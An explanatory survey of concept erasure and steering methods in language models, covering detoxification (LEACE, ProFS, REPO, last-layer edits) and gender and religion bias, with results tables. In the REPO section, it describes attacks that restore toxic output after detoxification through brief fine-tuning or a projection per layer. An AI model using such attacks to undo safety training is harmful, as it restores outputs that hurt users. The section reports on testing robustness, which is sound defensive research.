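| Edit | Component after toxic prompts | Component after benign prompts | Chance of the word after toxic prompts | Chance of the word after benign prompts |
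|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 4.7% | 0.09% |
| LEACE | 3 | 3 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Zero projection | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Mean matching | 1 | 1 | 0.09% | 0.09% |

LEACE sets the component to its overall average, 3, for every prompt. This makes the toxic word about seven times less likely after toxic prompts and about seven times more likely after benign ones. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, its probability falls from 2.4% to 0.67%. A researcher who tested this model on toxic prompts would therefore conclude that erasure reduces toxicity, while one who used only non-toxic prompts, as Singh and colleagues did, would conclude that it increases toxicity.

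The size of the effect also depends on the data used to fit LEACE. If nine in ten prompts were benign, the overall average would be 1.4, and the odds of the word after benign prompts would rise by only about 50%.

Setting the projection to zero makes the word less likely after both kinds of prompt, but only because both values were positive. If they had been −1 and −5, it would have made the word more likely after both. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that the origin is not a meaningful default, so the reference value matters. Mean matching makes toxic prompts behave like benign ones and leaves benign prompts alone.

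"Removing toxicity" can thus refer to three edits with different predicted effects. After any of them, a probe of the edited component could no longer tell the two kinds of prompt apart. You can't tell from a method's name which edit it resembles. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that pushes hidden states along toxic continuations to match those along benign ones. Although the title says "erasure", the target is the benign state, as in mean matching. The paper explains informally that this works because if the final hidden states match, the next-token probabilities must match too.

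### Erasure as a special case of steering

*MidSteer*, which also proves that plain projection equals LEACE for suitably standardised data, puts erasure and steering into one formula. Given a source concept, such as toxicity, and a target concept, such as helpfulness, the method finds the smallest affine edit that makes hidden states covary with the source label exactly as they used to covary with the target label. A linear probe should then respond to text with the source concept as it would to text with the target concept.

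Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of the hidden state with the source and target labels, w the direction of a least-squares probe for the source, and μ the overall mean. For one source and one target, the solution simplifies to

new x = x + (c₂ − c₁) (w · (x − μ))/(w · c₁)

Erasure can be seen as steering towards a target label that carries no information. If the label is the same for every text, nothing can covary with it, so c₂ is zero and the formula becomes LEACE.

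The effect also depends on the strength of the edit, a number β that multiplies the part LEACE subtracts. Setting β = 1 makes the class means coincide, which is erasure, while β = 2 swaps them. In the log-odds example, doubling the strength of LEACE would set the component to 1 after toxic prompts and 5 after benign ones, making the toxic word about 55 times more likely after benign prompts. The researchers saw this kind of swap in an image model. When they doubled the strength of LEACE to turn horses into motorcycles, prompts for motorcycles produced images that resembled horses. The MidSteer edit left the images for motorcycle prompts almost unchanged.

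The paper's appendix comes closer to testing the warning about erasure than Singh and colleagues did. The researchers edited the attention outputs in every layer of two chat models, which then continued toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Detoxify scored the results:

| Edit | Llama-2-7B-chat | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.265 |
| Plain projection, β = 1 | 0.385 | 0.268 |
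| LEACE, β = 1 | 0.374 | 0.275 |
| MidSteer, β = 1 | 0.388 | 0.283 |
| MidSteer, β = 5 | 0.281 | 0.256 |

Toxicity rose slightly in all four erasure tests, by 0.003 to 0.014. But the paper gives no error bars, and these differences are smaller than the apparent noise. For example, as β increased from 1 to 5, Qwen's scores under LEACE were 0.275, 0.268, 0.246, 0.273 and 0.244. Erasure probably had little effect either way.

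Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. The experiment aimed to turn toxicity into helpfulness, so the edits at β = 1 probably erased the contrast between those two concepts rather than the contrast between toxic and non-toxic text. Information about toxicity could also bypass the edits through the feed-forward parts of each layer. Since all the prompts were toxic, the experiment couldn't show whether LEACE makes output more toxic after benign prompts, as the log-odds example predicts.

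Steering succeeded only at high strength. At β = 1, where the source should in theory match the target, MidSteer made both models slightly more toxic. Its best result, 0.281 for Llama, came at β = 5, and the model's scores for helpfulness and for handling unrelated topics did not get worse. Researchers can use the formula to find the smallest edit that changes what a linear probe detects, but not to find how large an edit is needed to change what the model writes.

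### Detecting toxicity and producing it

In the log-odds example, the component that distinguishes toxic prompts also made toxic words more likely, but it could instead make them less likely. Suppose training has taught a chat model to reply more politely when someone is abusive, so that the component adds −4 to the log-odds of a toxic word after toxic prompts and 0 after benign ones. The gap between the two kinds of prompt is still 4, so a probe would detect toxicity equally well, all else being equal. LEACE sets both values to −2, which multiplies the odds of a toxic word after toxic prompts by about seven. Mean matching sets the value for toxic prompts to 0, which multiplies those odds by about 55. Steering towards benign text would thus remove more of the model's politeness than erasure would.

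A direction can therefore detect a concept without producing it. Some directions that detect toxicity may make toxic words more likely when added to the hidden state, and some may make them less likely. Others may do neither, for instance because they track a topic that often attracts abuse rather than toxicity itself. To find out what effect a direction has, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see what the model writes.

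For at least some concepts, there are directions that both detect the concept and suppress it. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. For each head, they computed the difference between its mean outputs with and without a concept, then added multiples of this difference while the model ran. They tested three models on five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), wealth-seeking and myopia (a preference for short-term rewards).

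In all 15 combinations of model and concept, the researchers found heads where the difference detected the concept well but adding the difference weakened the concept in the model's answers. One such direction, for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B, had an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less. They selected the three strongest cases for each combination, so the results show that inverted directions exist but not how common they are.

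They also found a way to identify inverted directions with 82% accuracy without generating any text. Adding an ordinary direction in one head usually makes later heads respond as if the concept were present, while adding an inverted one makes them respond as if it were absent. The researchers used this difference to correct a popular method that steers the heads whose directions detect a concept best. Reversing the sign for the heads that looked inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

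None of the five concepts was toxicity, and the experiments added directions instead of erasing them. But if toxicity has such directions too, erasing one could weaken a mechanism that keeps toxic words out of the model's answers. This would be a more specific reason for erasure to backfire than the one Singh and colleagues give, and it would also apply to steering.

Even when a direction helps produce toxicity, researchers may measure it at the wrong point in the text. Singh and colleagues fitted their maps to hidden states at the end of finished comments, after the insult has already appeared. During generation, however, the hidden state just before the insult is the one that matters. They suggest that this mismatch may partly explain why their maps performed worse than the best methods.

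One way around the problem is to choose where to intervene based on the effect on output. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for a small set of attention heads that are necessary and sufficient for toxic generation, then steer or retrain them. On three datasets of toxic and hateful text, this reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the methods they compared it with, and the text remained fluent.

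## What has projecting out toxicity done to models' output?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve erasing toxicity from a recent model with INLP or LEACE, confirming with new probes that it is gone, and scoring what the model then writes. The closest experiment is in the *MidSteer* appendix, where LEACE barely changed the toxicity of two chat models, but it probably erased the contrast between toxicity and helpfulness. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) lists lower toxicity as a benefit of concept erasure but cites only *Representation Surgery*, whose toxicity experiments used steering.

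Simai and colleagues had the means to run the experiment. They trained an encoder that turns a hidden state h into a version z without the concept, and a decoder that rebuilds the hidden state from z and a label. But they did not let Qwen2.5-7B write from the erased version. They decoded z once with each label and added the difference to the original hidden state:

new h = h + β (decode(z, non-toxic) − decode(z, toxic))

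Simai and colleagues' method also steers the model, with a shift that can differ from one hidden state to the next. It lowered toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074, about as much as MiMiC did when the continuations stayed equally relevant to their prompts, and its text was slightly more fluent than MiMiC's. They compared their method with INLP for erasing gender and race, but only with other steering methods for reducing toxicity.

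Other researchers have projected toxic directions, chosen by various methods, out of sentence vectors, weights and hidden states, or have retrained models to similar effect. Most of these edits made output less toxic, but it is much less clear whether the models lost the concept of toxicity or only stopped writing certain words.

### A classifier's verdict on BERT

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, looked for a small set of directions that carry toxicity in BERT's sentence vectors. They needed pairs of sentences that differed in toxicity and little else, so they made each pair by masking words in a sentence. They used a toxicity classifier to find the word whose removal lowered the sentence's toxicity most, masked it, and repeated this until the estimated probability of toxicity fell below 25%. In one comment, for example,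 they masked the word "idiot".

Wang and colleagues subtracted the vector of each masked sentence from that of its original, which gave a large set of difference vectors. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, and picked seven directions, partly by trial and error. They then set every sentence's components along these directions to zero.

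Wang and colleagues rejected the kind of compromise that LEACE makes. Researchers removing gender bias want a point halfway between male and female, but Wang and colleagues argued that a point halfway between toxic and non-toxic would still be half toxic. This is reasonable, though setting the projection to zero doesn't guarantee a non-toxic result either, since the origin may not lie on the non-toxic side.

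Wang and colleagues tested the edit by training a linear classifier for each of three corpora: Civil Comments (from a commenting platform), comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and RealToxicityPrompts. Each test set had 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic texts. Before the edit, the classifiers correctly flagged 834, 867 and 890 of the toxic texts. When they projected out a subspace from Civil Comments or Wikipedia, the classifiers for the other corpora flagged less than 5% as many toxic texts as before. The subspace from RealToxicityPrompts worked less well, as the Wikipedia classifier still flagged 170 toxic comments, about 20% of the original number.

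This shows that the subspaces transfer between corpora, but not that they contain all the information about toxicity. After the edit, the classifiers labelled almost everything non-toxic, and on Civil Comments the false positives fell from 300 to zero. Shifting every sentence's representation by the same amount towards the non-toxic side of the classifier's boundary would have had the same effect without removing any information.

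Removing single directions seems to have shifted the classifier's predictions toward one class. The unedited classifier labeled 1,001 of what appear to be 2,000 Wikipedia comments toxic, correctly or not. Removing only the first direction lowered this to 217, but removing only the fifth raised it to 1,978. Deleting information should make a classifier worse at telling comments apart, but that doesn't explain why it would label nearly all of them toxic. A zero projection can cause this because it also removes the average component along the direction, and the old classifier's threshold depends on that average.

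Wang and colleagues did not train a new classifier on the edited vectors, which would have shown whether toxicity was still recognisable. They also chose not to generate text, because they could not have separated the effect of the projection from the effect of turning vectors back into text.

They checked how much the edit changed the sentences by measuring the cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. It averaged 0.68 to 0.81, which they took as a sign that the meaning had mostly survived. But they also reported an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 after masking the offensive words. If both figures come from the same kind of vector, the projection removed much more than the offensive words had contributed.

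### Projecting toxicity out of the weights

Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, did measure generated text. Their method, ProFS, edits a model's weights once, so the model needs no further intervention while it writes. It has four steps:

1. Run pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and subtract their hidden states, pair by pair.
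2. Remove from each difference the component along the average non-toxic hidden state, which mostly reflects common words such as "the" and "and".
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to the differences at each layer and keep the strongest directions, two for GPT-2 and ten for larger models.
4. From a middle layer upwards, project these directions out of the matrix that produces the output of each feed-forward network.

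In each edited layer, ProFS replaces the output matrix W of the feed-forward network with (I − P)W, where P is the projection onto the toxic directions. The feed-forward networks in these layers can then add nothing to a hidden state along those directions. Attention and the layers below still can, so the hidden states may still contain a toxic component, and ProFS does not guarantee that linear probes will fail to detect it.

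Uppaal and colleagues tested ProFS on GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), using a subset of RealToxicityPrompts that tends to elicit toxic text. With 500 sentence pairs, ProFS lowered the average Detoxify score from 48.0% to 26.8% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 29.7 to 32.5. Even with 50 pairs, it reduced toxicity considerably. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that makes preferred texts more likely relative to rejected ones, lowered the score only to 36.4% with 2,000 pairs.

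Swapping the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of the pairs made almost no difference to ProFS but badly affected DPO. Swapping a pair's labels turns its difference t into −t. ProFS's directions depend only on the sum of t tᵀ over all pairs, which stays the same because (−t)(−t)ᵀ = t tᵀ, so the method finds an axis without identifying which end is toxic.

ProFS is better evidence about removal than the steering experiments are, because it doesn't require choosing a sign. A steering vector with the wrong sign would push the model towards toxic text. The success of ProFS suggests that removing a component can reduce toxicity without a deliberate push towards benign text. However, the result covers only prompts that invite toxicity. In the earlier log-odds example, erasure reduced toxicity after toxic prompts but increased it after benign ones, and this experiment could not have detected such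 an increase.

The second step, which protects common words, was essential. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped it, the toxicity score fell to 9.9%, much lower than with the full method, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, including strings of punctuation. *LinEAS* (2025) treats the toxicity results of two steering methods as invalid because those methods also damaged the text.

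The directions suggest what ProFS removes. Uppaal and colleagues compared the directions from one GPT-2 layer with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. The first two directions were closest to swear words and words such as "damn" and "stupid". The third and fourth were closest to words about disclaimers, nations and globalisation. With only two directions removed, GPT-2 mainly lost some of its tendency to write offensive words. The researchers' main experiments measured toxicity, fluency and general ability, but not whether the edited model could still recognise an insult.

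Removing the most toxic parts of the feed-forward networks individually is much less effective. Each network outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the 500 vectors that best matched a toxicity probe. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, a small recent model.

They attribute this to negative weights. A vector that promotes harmless words when its weight is positive can promote swear words when it is negative, so the remaining vectors can reproduce what the removed ones contributed. Removing a whole subspace from the output matrix prevents this, because no combination of the edited vectors can point into that subspace.

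Duan and colleagues also criticise ProFS for finding the directions separately in each layer. In the Qwen model, the strongest direction at layers 21 and 22 matched swear words, but the one at layer 27 matched words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting". A layer-by-layer edit may therefore remove unrelated content from some layers. Their method, GLOSS, pools candidate directions from all layers, ranks them by how many of the nearest tokens are on a list of bad words, and projects the resulting subspace out of every feed-forward network. All six models tested produced less toxic text after GLOSS than after ProFS. The word list makes the target explicit, although the researchers point out that another measure of toxicity could replace it. They trained the probes used to find toxic vectors on the unedited models, so the probes' accuracy of over 94% does not measure recognition of toxicity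 after the edit.

### Suppressing words at the last layer

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Representation Surgery*, edit a model's hidden states as it generates text. They choose directions by their effect on the output. They criticise earlier methods for choosing directions that differ between toxic and non-toxic text, since such directions may predict toxicity without causing it.

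First, they let a model continue 2,000 toxic prompts. They removed each token of a continuation in turn and labelled it toxic if a classifier's score for the text fell by enough. For each toxic token, they then calculated how a small change in the last hidden state would affect the log-probability of that token. This gradient has a simple form if the model scores tokens by a plain matrix multiplication:

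gradient = vector of the toxic token − average vector of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities

The vectors here are the stored ones with which the model scores its vocabulary. A singular value decomposition of many such gradients yields the main toxic directions. With P for the projection onto them, the edit is

new h = h − β P h

The edit works quite directly on the scores of offensive words. If a token's gradient lies entirely within the removed subspace, the edit at β = 1 lowers the token's score to the weighted average score of all tokens. At β = 0.5, the value the researchers chose for Mistral-7B, it halves the token's lead over that average.

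They tested four models on the same challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts, scored 20 tokens of each continuation with Detoxify, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They also tested ProFS, which they call DETOX, using the models that Uppaal and colleagues had released:

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | Toxicity, ProFS | Toxicity, last-layer edit | Perplexity, unedited | Perplexity, ProFS | Perplexity, last-layer edit |
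|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.3% | 28.7% | 25.9% | 9.0 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.9% | 42.3% | 36.2% | 13.4 | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54.3% | 24.5% | 53.9% | 30.0 | 33.5 | 30.2 |

The last-layer edit reduced toxicity more than ProFS did on the three larger models. It made their output somewhat less fluent, but average accuracy on seven standard tests of reasoning and comprehension barely changed. Combining the two edits lowered Mistral-7B's toxicity further, to 29.7%, so the last-layer edit removed some toxicity that ProFS had left.

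The last-layer edit barely changed GPT-2's toxicity. The researchers suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control, but ProFS more than halved the same model's toxicity. A likelier reason is that the edit was too weak, since perplexity hardly changed either.

In further tests on Mistral-7B, toxicity fell steadily as β increased. Perplexity stayed close to its original value at first but rose sharply from about β = 0.7. When the researchers applied the edit to one layer at a time, it had little effect in early and middle layers and the largest effect in the last. The researchers interpret this to mean that later layers hold the meaning-related representations that directly govern word choice.

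However, these results don't show that the concept of toxicity is located in the last layer. The method builds its subspace from the last layer's influence on offensive tokens, so the subspace should matter most there. Later layers can also restore what an edit removes from an early layer, using information from other directions or other tokens, but no layer comes after the last one to do this.

The architecture is an even stronger reason to think the model kept the concept. The edit changes only the last hidden state, which the model uses only to score the next token, so it can change which words the model writes. When the model processes later tokens, attention reads from the hidden states inside the layers, which the edit leaves alone. For any given text, every earlier hidden state is therefore the same with the edit as without it, and a probe at those layers would detect toxicity just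 as well as before. The same is true of the steering experiments that edited only the last hidden state of GPT-2.

Some of the edited continuations show how narrow the change can be. One prompt ends by calling a television host "full of", which the unedited Mistral-7B completes with a swear word and the edited model completes with "it". "Full of it" is much the same insult, but Detoxify scores the new text at 0.0007. After another prompt, which calls someone ignorant, the edited model remarks that it is not a fan of curse words. The edited model could therefore still be rude and still write about swearing. The evidence suggests that the edit suppresses toxic words just before output.

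Singh, Xu and colleagues did not test recognition in their main experiments, but their best results, like those in *GAPS*, depended on something that could still recognise toxicity. When a separate classifier strengthened the edit only where it predicted toxicity, Mistral-7B's toxicity fell to 28.6% and its perplexity was 8.6, both better than when editing the last layer every time.

### Training a model until toxic text looks benign

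*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* presents REPO, which trains the hidden states of toxic continuations to match those of benign ones. REPO changes the whole model through training rather than applying a projection. Unlike INLP and LEACE, it is designed to defeat nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones.

The method uses prompts that each have one toxic and one benign continuation. A small neural network, the discriminator, is attached to the last layer before the output and trained to classify each token's hidden state as coming from a toxic or a benign continuation. At the same time, the language model is trained to produce hidden states that the discriminator misclassifies. A second objective keeps the model's predictions on benign text close to those of the original model, which prevents training from defeating the discriminator by making all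 hidden states useless.

On RealToxicityPrompts, REPO lowered GPT-2 small's Perspective toxicity score from 0.512 to 0.191, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2. GPT-2 medium's score fell from 0.513 to 0.206, and Gemma-2B's fell from 0.486 to 0.215. Gemma-2B's accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 42%.

REPO with a linear discriminator also lowered GPT-2 small's toxicity, to 0.240. This was about 85% of the reduction achieved with the nonlinear discriminator, at nearly the same perplexity. For this model, making toxic and benign text hard to separate linearly was enough for most of the benefit. This isn't a test of LEACE, because REPO changes the weights and moves toxic states towards benign ones instead of towards a shared average. But it suggests that the gap between linear and nonlinear erasure may matter less for output than for probes.

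The researchers then tried to bring the toxic behaviour back by training the models further on ten toxic examples. In GPT-2 medium, this raised the toxicity score from 0.206 to 0.294, undoing 29% of REPO's reduction. The same training undid 46% of DPO's reduction. In Gemma-2B, it undid only 15% of REPO's reduction.

Another attack needed no training. For each layer, the researchers calculated the average difference between the original and detoxified models' hidden states on toxic text, then projected this direction out while the detoxified model wrote. GPT-2 medium's toxicity score rose to 0.308, so one projection per layer undid a third of the improvement. Some of the ability to write toxic text must have survived in the weights, hidden by a shift that a linear edit could remove. Gemma-2B's score barely moved, from 0.215 to 0.217, so REPO may have removed more of that ability there, or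 this attack may have missed what remained.

It is uncertain whether the detoxified models still recognise toxicity. The discriminator was trained to detect it throughout, but that isn't an independent test, because the model was trained to evade that same discriminator. Simai and colleagues warn that classifiers trained afterwards may recover a concept that this kind of adversarial training appears to have hidden. The main experiments with REPO include no such classifier.

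Indirect evidence suggests that part of the information about toxicity remains. In an example with GPT-2 small, REPO changed hidden states mainly in the deeper layers and at the toxic tokens, so probes at earlier layers would probably still work. The model did become much worse at predicting toxic text, with its perplexity on toxic continuations rising from 18.1 to 70.8. But a model could become less able, or at least less likely, to produce toxic text and still detect that a finished comment is abusive.

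### Training on 4chan before steering

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and three co-researchers tested whether removing toxicity after training works better if a model first learns more about it. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of filtered web text. To this they added posts from the forum 4chan, which made up from 0% to 25% of the training data in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

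The researchers expected rare concepts to share directions with unrelated ones, because a model represents far more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so they can't each have their own direction. In a tiny model with a four-dimensional hidden state, the direction for a rare pattern overlapped less with other directions as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, adding toxic training data should reduce the overlap between its direction and others, and steering along it should do less harm to other abilities.

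To measure recognition of toxicity, they trained a linear probe on each attention head, using 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and benign statements about demographic groups. Raising the share of 4chan data from 0% to 25% improved the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the number of heads with very accurate probes grew more noticeably.

The researchers steered the models by shifting the outputs of 30 chosen attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. The model with 10% 4chan data responded best. The table shows its Perspective scores on RealToxicityPrompts (0 to 100) next to those of the model without 4chan data. A lower loss means the model predicts ordinary web text better.

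| Steering | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was considerably more toxic than the clean model. At each steering strength it was less toxic, but from medium strength upwards it also lost more of its ability to predict ordinary text than the clean model did. It is therefore fairer to compare them at a similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a toxicity of 14.3 and a loss of 2.85. With strong steering, the clean model had a toxicity of 13.3 and a loss of 2.88. In this comparison, the 4chan data gave no advantage on these prompts.

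At weak strength, the 4chan model matched the clean model's medium-strength toxicity at a lower loss. On ToxiGen prompts, the same two settings with similar losses gave toxicity scores of 8.2 for the 4chan model and 19.8 for the clean one. These results support the claim that toxic pretraining can make a model easier to detoxify, but they don't show that it makes strong steering less damaging.

The 4chan data helped with DPO as well as with steering. After DPO, the model trained without 4chan data scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the one trained with 10% scored 13.0. DPO doesn't require anyone to identify a toxic direction, so a better steering direction can't fully explain the benefit. The extra data must have changed the model in a way that ordinary training could also exploit.

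However, models that were better at detecting toxicity were not always easier to steer away from it. Detection kept improving as the researchers added more 4chan data, but toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan data and then rose. The researchers measured detection only before steering, so we can't tell from their results whether the steered models could still detect toxicity.

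## Does erasing social bias change what a model says?

Researchers have tested INLP and LEACE directly on social bias, but not on toxicity. Many of these tests measure what a classifier can predict from a model's hidden states rather than what the model writes. In the best-known test, the classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies.

### Guessing professions from biographies

A classifier's true positive rate for surgeons is the share of actual surgeons it labels as surgeons. If it correctly labels 80% of male surgeons and 60% of female ones, its true-positive-rate gap for that profession is 0.20. To summarise all 28 professions in the Bias in Bios dataset, researchers square each profession's gap, average the squares and take the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than small ones, and rare professions count as much as common ones.

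In *Representation Surgery*, Singh and colleagues represented each biography by one hidden state from the last layer of BERT, GPT-2 or Llama 2 7B. They edited these hidden states, then trained a new logistic regression on them to predict the profession. LEACE edited every hidden state. The two steering maps, mean matching and MiMiC, edited only those that a small neural network classed as male, shifting them towards the female ones.

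| Model | Gap, unedited | Gap, LEACE | Gap, mean matching | Gap, MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

None of these edits lowered the profession classifier's accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points. LEACE removed almost half of the gap in GPT-2, but only 12% of it in BERT and 7% in Llama 2. MiMiC did better on all three models.

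Most of the gap can survive even when no linear probe can detect gender, partly because the researchers retrained the profession classifier. *LEACE* reports a similar experiment on BERT that measured the gap with and without retraining. When the original classifier read the edited hidden states, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After retraining on them, the classifier was slightly more accurate, but the gap rose back to 0.158. The retrained classifier evidently used other information that worked differently for men and women.

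LEACE gives women and men the same average hidden state overall, whereas the gap compares women and men within a profession. Equalising the overall averages can widen the gap when professions are unevenly divided between the genders. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state averages 0 for nurses and 10 for surgeons, regardless of gender, and another coordinate records gender. If 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, women average 2 on the first coordinate and men average 8. With equal numbers of women and men, LEACE adds 3 to this coordinate for every woman and subtracts 3 for every man. Female surgeons then average 13 and male surgeons 7, so a classifier that draws the line at 5 will miss more of the male surgeons than the female ones, even though both groups had the same average before the edit.

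A third reason is that choosing among many professions is not a linear operation, even when each profession's score is computed linearly. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give an example in two dimensions. Suppose women's biographies fall in the top-right and bottom-left quarters of a plane, and men's in the other two. Both groups have their mean at the centre, so a linear probe for gender fails. But a classifier with four classes can assign one class to each quarter, so its choice reveals the gender. They prove, under certain assumptions, that a classifier with only two classes can't leak gender this way.

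They confirmed the leak on BERT's hidden states for the biographies, after erasing gender with a different linear method. Classifiers with four to eight classes recovered gender almost perfectly, but they had been trained to leak, so an ordinary profession classifier may leak much less. The result also matters for text generation, because a language model's last step chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. This step uses a softmax, a nonlinear function, to turn scores into probabilities, so it could recover an erased concept. Researchers had argued that it could not because they treated the step as linear.

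Another experiment by Singh and colleagues fits this account. They used hidden states from Llama 2 7B to classify tweets in African-American English and Standard American English as positive or negative. The more unevenly the two dialects were divided between positive and negative tweets, the larger the classifier's gap between dialects became. After steering, the gap no longer depended on this imbalance. Mean matching did about as well as MiMiC with only two classes to choose from. Steering barely changed accuracy when the dialects were evenly divided. When 95% of the positive tweets were in African-American English, accuracy after steering was only 63.5%, presumably because the classifier could no longer use dialect as a shortcut.

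Small changes in the gap may have nothing to do with the erased concept. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) includes a control that erases random directions instead of the ones that carry the concept. The paper uses SAL, the spectral method, to reduce a gap associated with users' display names on four question-and-answer forums. On the forum about English, SAL reduced the gap from 10.2 to 7.6 points, but random erasure alone reduced it to 8.3. On Stack Overflow, SAL reduced it from 4.5 to 2.6, and random erasure only to 4.3. On Super User, SAL made the gap larger. The biography comparison has no such control, so the 0.010 drop with LEACE on Llama 2 could be an effect of editing in general.

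### Bias by neighbours

MiMiC's advantage relates to a problem that researchers first noticed in word vectors. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined vectors from which earlier researchers had removed the component along a gender direction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words such as "she" than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also have female associations. They called this bias by neighbours and measured it as the share of a word's nearest neighbours that originally leaned male or female.

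The geometry explains why it survives. Projecting out one direction changes the distance between two words as follows:

new squared distance = old squared distance − (difference along the removed direction)²

"Nurse" and "receptionist" both leaned female, so they differed little along the gender direction, and removing it hardly changes the distance between them.

Gonen and Goldberg used k-means to sort the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' gender leanings with 99.9% accuracy before the edit and 92.5% after it. K-means separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear probe could have told the words apart about as well. The earlier edit therefore almost certainly did not achieve linear guardedness. INLP removes many more directions and breaks up these two clusters, but a profession's nearest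 neighbours still largely reflect its original bias.

Biographies can cluster in the same way. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the means of the two groups' hidden states and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices. The expected squared distance between two randomly chosen biographies is

- 2 tr Σ₁ if both belong to the first group
- |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ if they belong to different groups.

LEACE makes the means equal, which removes the term |μ₁ − μ₂|², but it doesn't make the spreads equal. If women's biographies vary less than men's, two women's biographies will still be closer to each other, on average, than a woman's and a man's. MiMiC also equalises the covariance matrices, which makes the two average distances the same.

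This is only an average over all pairs, so Singh and colleagues also looked at each biography's 128 nearest neighbours. After MiMiC, about 52% of them shared the biography's gender, close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet MiMiC left more than half of the original gap in BERT and Llama 2, so mixing the two groups evenly on average is evidently not enough to make a profession classifier treat them alike.

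### Erasing gender and religion while GPT-2 writes

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, applied INLP to text generation. They started from sentences such as "The man performing surgery on a patient is a". A model should favour "doctor" because of the surgery, but no more than it would if the sentence began with "The woman". An edit therefore has to remove the association between gender and "doctor" while keeping the one between surgery and "doctor".

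Their method, A-INLP, uses a linear classifier trained to detect gender or religion in the text so far. At each step, it projects the classifier's directions out of the vector that represents this text, and computes a second set of next-token probabilities from the result. It then blends the two sets:

final probability = α · (probability after INLP) + (1 − α) · (original probability)

Setting α to 0 leaves GPT-2 unchanged, and setting it to 1 applies INLP in full. In one version, the researchers chose a single α for the whole text. In the other, the method calculates α anew for each token. It looks at the most likely next tokens and keeps those that score highly on a gender or religion axis, such as "captain" or "midwife". The value of α is the average bias score of these tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. If "captain" has probability 0.3 and bias 0.8, and "midwife" has probability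 0.1 and bias 0.4, then

α = (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4)/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.7

The researchers intended α to reflect how likely the next word is to show bias, but the formula doesn't quite do this. If both words were a hundred times less likely, α would still be 0.7, because the probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator.

INLP at full strength was the fairest version on most measures but damaged the model's predictions most. A-INLP gave a better compromise between fairness and prediction quality. On prompts about how much respect a person receives, GPT-2's continuations portrayed men and women negatively at rates that differed by 0.160, and A-INLP reduced this difference to 0.003. On prompts about occupations, the difference fell from 0.084 to 0.034.

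Human raters saw a smaller improvement. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average fairness rating of sentences about religious groups rose from 3.93 to 4.00, while their clarity rating fell from 4.97 to 4.93. The difference in fairness ratings between groups fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Some individual sentences changed a lot. For example, GPT-2 described a Muslim man as known for extremism and terrorism, and the edited model described him as known for his complexity.

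The classifier behind the projection detected the bias class of simple template sentences with 88% accuracy, but only about 64% on sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. INLP can only remove what its classifiers detect, so it probably left much of the information about bias class in ordinary prose. Liang and colleagues found bias in these sentences much harder to reduce.

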